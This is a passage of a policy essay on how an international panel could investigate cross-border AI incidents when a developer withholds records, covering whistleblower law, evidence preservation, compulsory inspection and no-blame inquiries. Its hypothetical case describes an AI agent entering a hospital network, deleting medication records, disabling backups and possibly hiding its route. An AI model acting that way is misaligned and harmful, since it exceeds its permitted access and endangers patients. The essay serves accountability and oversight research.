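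Developers will rarely refuse all access. They may instead offer a briefing by lawyers, a selection of transcripts, or a review that they can edit. The panel should accept partial access if it can describe the limits publicly and check the selection, as METR did with its random sample of messages. It should record what it asked for, what the developer offered and why the offer fell short. If the developer's reason is a trade secret, the panel can propose that one member read the file on the developer's premises without taking a copy. If the developer rejects this too, trade secrecy is a much weaker reason for refusing.

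### Evidence that doesn't depend on the developer

The panel should hear from the victim and the companies that carried the traffic before it hears from the developer. It should also look for people outside the company who hold relevant records for other reasons. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who reviewed the relevant system before the incident may have kept dated notes. Confidentiality terms would probably prevent the auditor from volunteering them, so the panel would need the host state's help to get them.

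An event may have few human witnesses, perhaps only a night nurse who saw a screen go blank. The panel then cannot compare many witness accounts, as it could in a torture inquiry, and needs independent machine records instead. A hospital's log and a network company's log count as separate sources, because an intruder who altered one would not necessarily have altered the other. Three files from the same compromised server count as one source, because the intruder could have altered them all.

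If the model is on public sale, the panel can also run a test that the developer can't easily prevent. It can buy ordinary access, give the model a copy of the hospital's systems in a sealed environment, and watch what it does. The panel should do this in the first days, before the developer changes or withdraws the model. If the model repeats the damage in several runs, the panel will know that it is capable of causing the damage, but not that it did so at the hospital. A failure to repeat the damage would prove little, because the incident may have involved a different version or fewer safeguards.

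### Present and former staff

Perhaps only a dozen engineers know why a test ran with a safeguard off, so their employer can work out which of them talked. That is harder for a state when hundreds of people may have seen its police beat protesters.

They also have money to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

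The European Commission has run an official channel for insiders, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, since November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider can use it to anonymously send reports and documents to the EU AI Office and answer follow-up questions. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office has seven working days to confirm receipt, fourteen to say whether it can handle the case, and normally three months to give feedback on what it has done. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation.

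That protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship, according to the explainer site artificialintelligenceact.eu. An engineer in San Francisco could therefore use the channel but might have no remedy in Europe if fired. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, says such people may qualify for US Securities and Exchange Commission protection and should see a lawyer first. Victims have a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but it is not anonymous and excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers under articles 53 to 55. A hospital harmed by such a model might therefore be unable to use the form.

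American law gives whistleblowers less protection. Sayidali and colleagues write that most state whistleblower laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, and much of what worries AI staff is legal. California's law protects some safety warnings, but only those about a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It might not protect an engineer who warns that an AI agent could shut down one hospital.

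The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also cover former employees and contractors. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to speed the original bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

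Even if Congress passes the whistleblower bill, a witness who speaks to an international panel may not be safe. Whistleblower laws usually protect reports to particular recipients, such as a regulator, a legislator or the employer. US trade-secret law gives immunity to someone who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but this doesn't cover telling a foreign investigator. The panel should pay for an independent lawyer for each witness, and the witness should normally report first to a recipient covered by the law. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes interviews in neutral settings with guarantees of safety, and asylum for whistleblowers. It rates both as feasible within a year, which seems optimistic for asylum, because another government would have to grant it against the wishes of the witness's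 own government.

A court order can help a willing witness, because a confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse anyone from testifying when a court requires it. Under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, a federal court may order a person or company in its district to give evidence for a foreign criminal investigation. A prosecutor in the victim's country could apply for such an order, but a fact-finding panel probably couldn't, because the Supreme Court limited the law in 2022 to governmental and intergovernmental bodies that decide cases. This gives the panel another reason to work alongside a prosecutor, although secrecy rules may delay the sharing of evidence.

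As with the Burundian lawyers, a record of when the developer learned that each witness was cooperating may later help prove a reprisal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns, and Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody in her position can prove otherwise.

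### Reply, finding and publication

Before it decides anything, the panel should send the developer its draft findings and enough of the evidence to answer them. The women's protocol gives a state six months to respond, but thirty days is reasonable for a company with a large legal department, with more time if it hands over new records. If a developer that has been silent for months then produces a decisive log, the panel should accept it, as the ILO commission accepted Myanmar's late document, and have someone check whether it is genuine.

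The inquiry should make separate findings on what happened, whose system did it, whether the developer took reasonable precautions, and whether the host state met its responsibilities. It should state the standard of proof for each finding, and "clear and convincing evidence" is a sensible minimum for assigning blame here too.

Deciding what to publish is harder for an AI panel than for a torture inquiry. A treaty body investigating torture mainly has to hide names. An AI panel may also hold a description of an unrepaired security flaw, a method for making a model more dangerous, or a developer's legitimate trade secrets. The best arrangement is a public report with a restricted annex for the regulators and the operators of vulnerable systems. Publishing everything would help attackers, while publishing nothing technical would leave readers to take the findings on trust. A technical referee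 with no tie to the developer should decide what to remove from the public report, and the report should mark each removal and give its category. The description of a flaw can stay in the annex until someone has repaired the flaw, but the referee should not remove material just because it embarrasses the developer. The developer's reply should appear in full beside the report.

Unlike a treaty body, the panel should announce the inquiry at the start so that other victims and witnesses can come forward.

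### Consequences

A panel appointed by vote could not fine anyone, but it could send its findings to regulators who can, and to the victim for use in court. The findings would have more effect if legislators changed the rules on liability. The draft SAFE AI Act, one of three serious frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a victim might not have to prove what the managers knew. The Act would also put government evaluators inside the companies, although most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

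Governments could agree in advance to penalize refusal, for example by suspending purchases from a developer until it produces the specified records. The penalty should end once it does, because a permanent ban would remove the incentive to cooperate, and a company that refuses for a bad reason may still be innocent of the incident.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose that early on Monday 1 March 2027 an AI agent enters the network of a public hospital in Chile, deletes its medication records and disables the backups. The hospital cancels operations for three days, and a patient dies during a transfer to another hospital. The agent worked from a machine rented from an American cloud company. The agent's developer, in California, was running an internal test, but nobody outside the developer knows that yet.

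The hospital copies its logs on 2 March and calls the police, who send a preservation request through the Budapest Convention's network on 3 March. A UN-appointed panel opens its inquiry on 8 March. By then, security researchers suspect one developer because of the way the agent writes its commands. On 10 March the panel asks the developer to confirm within three days that it has preserved its records, and to hand over five named items by 24 March. The developer replies on 24 March that its own review is continuing and that the items are trade secrets. It also refuses to let the panel read them on its premises.

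By 31 March, 30 days after the attack, the panel has the hospital's logs and the staff's accounts. In April the cloud company tells the police who rented the machine. US law allows it to disclose basic customer details voluntarily. The customer is a small business that knew nothing about the attack. Traffic records lead from its hijacked machine to an address belonging to the developer. The cloud company also finds a message of 27 February in which the developer asked about strange activity from that address. In June a former engineer, with a lawyer, describes an internal alert on 26 February. The panel sends its draft to the developer on 15 July. On 13 August the developer replies with a denial but provides no records.

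| Question | Day 30 (31 March) | Day 90 (30 May) | Day 180 (28 August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened at the hospital? | Established in outline | Established in detail | Unchanged |
| Did it cause the death? | No finding | Probable, from medical records and a pathologist | Unchanged |
| Whose system was it? | Suspicion only | Probable, from the traffic records | Clear and convincing, with the engineer's account |
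| What instructions did it have? | No finding | No finding | No finding, unless the engineer saw them |
| Did the developer have a warning? | No finding | Probable, from the message of 27 February | Clear and convincing, from the message and the engineer |
| Who decided to let the test continue? | No finding | No finding | No finding |

The panel can therefore report in August that the developer had a warning and that its agent did the damage two days after the developer wrote to the cloud company. It can't say what the managers understood or who decided to carry on. If one of the five items was the alert of 26 February, the developer's refusal adds a little to the evidence against it, because a harmless alert would have helped the developer's defence.

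This timetable assumes favourable circumstances. Without the engineer, the panel would probably have got no further than it had by day 90. If the hospital had called the police on 5 April instead of 2 March, any records kept for only 30 days would have been deleted. And if the agent had hidden its route by going through machines in a country that ignores preservation requests, the panel might never have identified the developer.

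### Compulsory inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any State party demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another State party, which has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites this as a precedent for international search warrants for AI facilities, perhaps with approval from a judge appointed with the host country's consent. Such warrants could help an inquiry enter a facility when the developer refuses access.

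But no state has ever used the power, according to the same study, so nobody knows whether a government would open its most secret site. The procedure also suits chemicals better than computers. After the inspectors arrive in the country, the state may take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, and it may protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment and logging off its computers. Traces of nerve agent can survive four days of cleaning, but a single command can delete a log, and an AI investigator would need to read the computers that the state may log off.

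Stricter rules could fix the delay but would make agreement harder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. It suggests checking only randomly chosen chips in the largest data centres, to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring. Companies could accept these checks more easily because they protect company secrets, but an investigator could not use them to find out why an agent deleted a hospital's records.

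### No-blame investigation

Aviation investigators try to prevent future accidents rather than assign liability. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the state where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the states that registered, operated, designed and built it may take part. A preliminary report normally follows within 30 days. Under similar rules, Chile would lead the inquiry in the hypothetical case and the United States would be entitled to take part, which is an attractive compromise between the victim's state and the developer's.

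Arnold and Llerena, two commentators quoted by the American news site Common Dreams, want a US body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, with power to compel documents and testimony. Under a more modest proposal from METR, reported by The Decoder, companies would systematically log cases of AI misbehaviour, and independent researchers would ideally lead, or at least review, investigations of the most serious ones. Current European law falls short of both proposals. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Act requires providers to investigate their own incidents but does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report the results, although a code of practice sets a higher standard for makers of general-purpose models.

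Engineers may speak more frankly to an inquiry that doesn't assign blame, and the developer has less reason to fight it. For most AI incidents this would be the best method. But it doesn't tell the victim who was responsible, and American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of damages suits. A no-blame inquiry also suits accidents better than concealment. ICAO, for example, used a separate fact-finding power to examine the deliberate diversion of flight FR4978. A developer that refuses access makes a no-blame inquiry difficult unless investigators can compel it to answer.

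### National regulators acting together

Regulators could also pool the powers they already have. In June 2024 the privacy commissioners of Canada and the United Kingdom opened a joint investigation of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company, after hackers took customers' data. They shared the work, and a year later both reported serious failings. Each applied its own law. The British regulator fined the company £2.31 million, while the Canadian one had no power to fine it.

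A joint inquiry by national regulators is the best of the three alternatives for an uncooperative company if the developer's home regulator takes part. It needs no treaty, and the home regulator can compel the company to hand over records that an international panel could only request. Without the home regulator, the others may have little evidence beyond correspondence. Governments that want their companies to win a technological race have reasons to stay out, and a country with no AI regulator may not be included. An international panel is most useful in those cases.

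### The case against a new international body

A new body might do harm. A developer could cooperate politely with a panel that has no powers and then tell a regulator that an inquiry was already under way. Rival governments could use membership to learn about each other's technology. Few people can read thousands of agent transcripts, and every one who joins an international secretariat is unavailable to a national authority that could seize those transcripts. If serious cross-border incidents turn out to be rare, the staff would have little work beyond writing guidelines.

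Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes an easier course in which existing institutions adopt protocols for incidents that affect their work, without waiting for governments to agree on a treaty. It mentions the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, and the UN's office for digital technologies. OpenAI has backed a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). But a company that supports a body to coordinate standards may still refuse one that questions its engineers.

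These objections are persuasive against a new organisation with a headquarters and permanent staff, but less so against an existing institution that keeps a list of vetted experts, a template letter asking developers to preserve evidence, and a small fund for witnesses' lawyers. This arrangement would cost little between incidents, and the panel could stand aside whenever a regulator with real powers took the case. It would have to be ready before an incident, because logs kept for only 30 days may be deleted while a victim waits for governments to choose three investigators.
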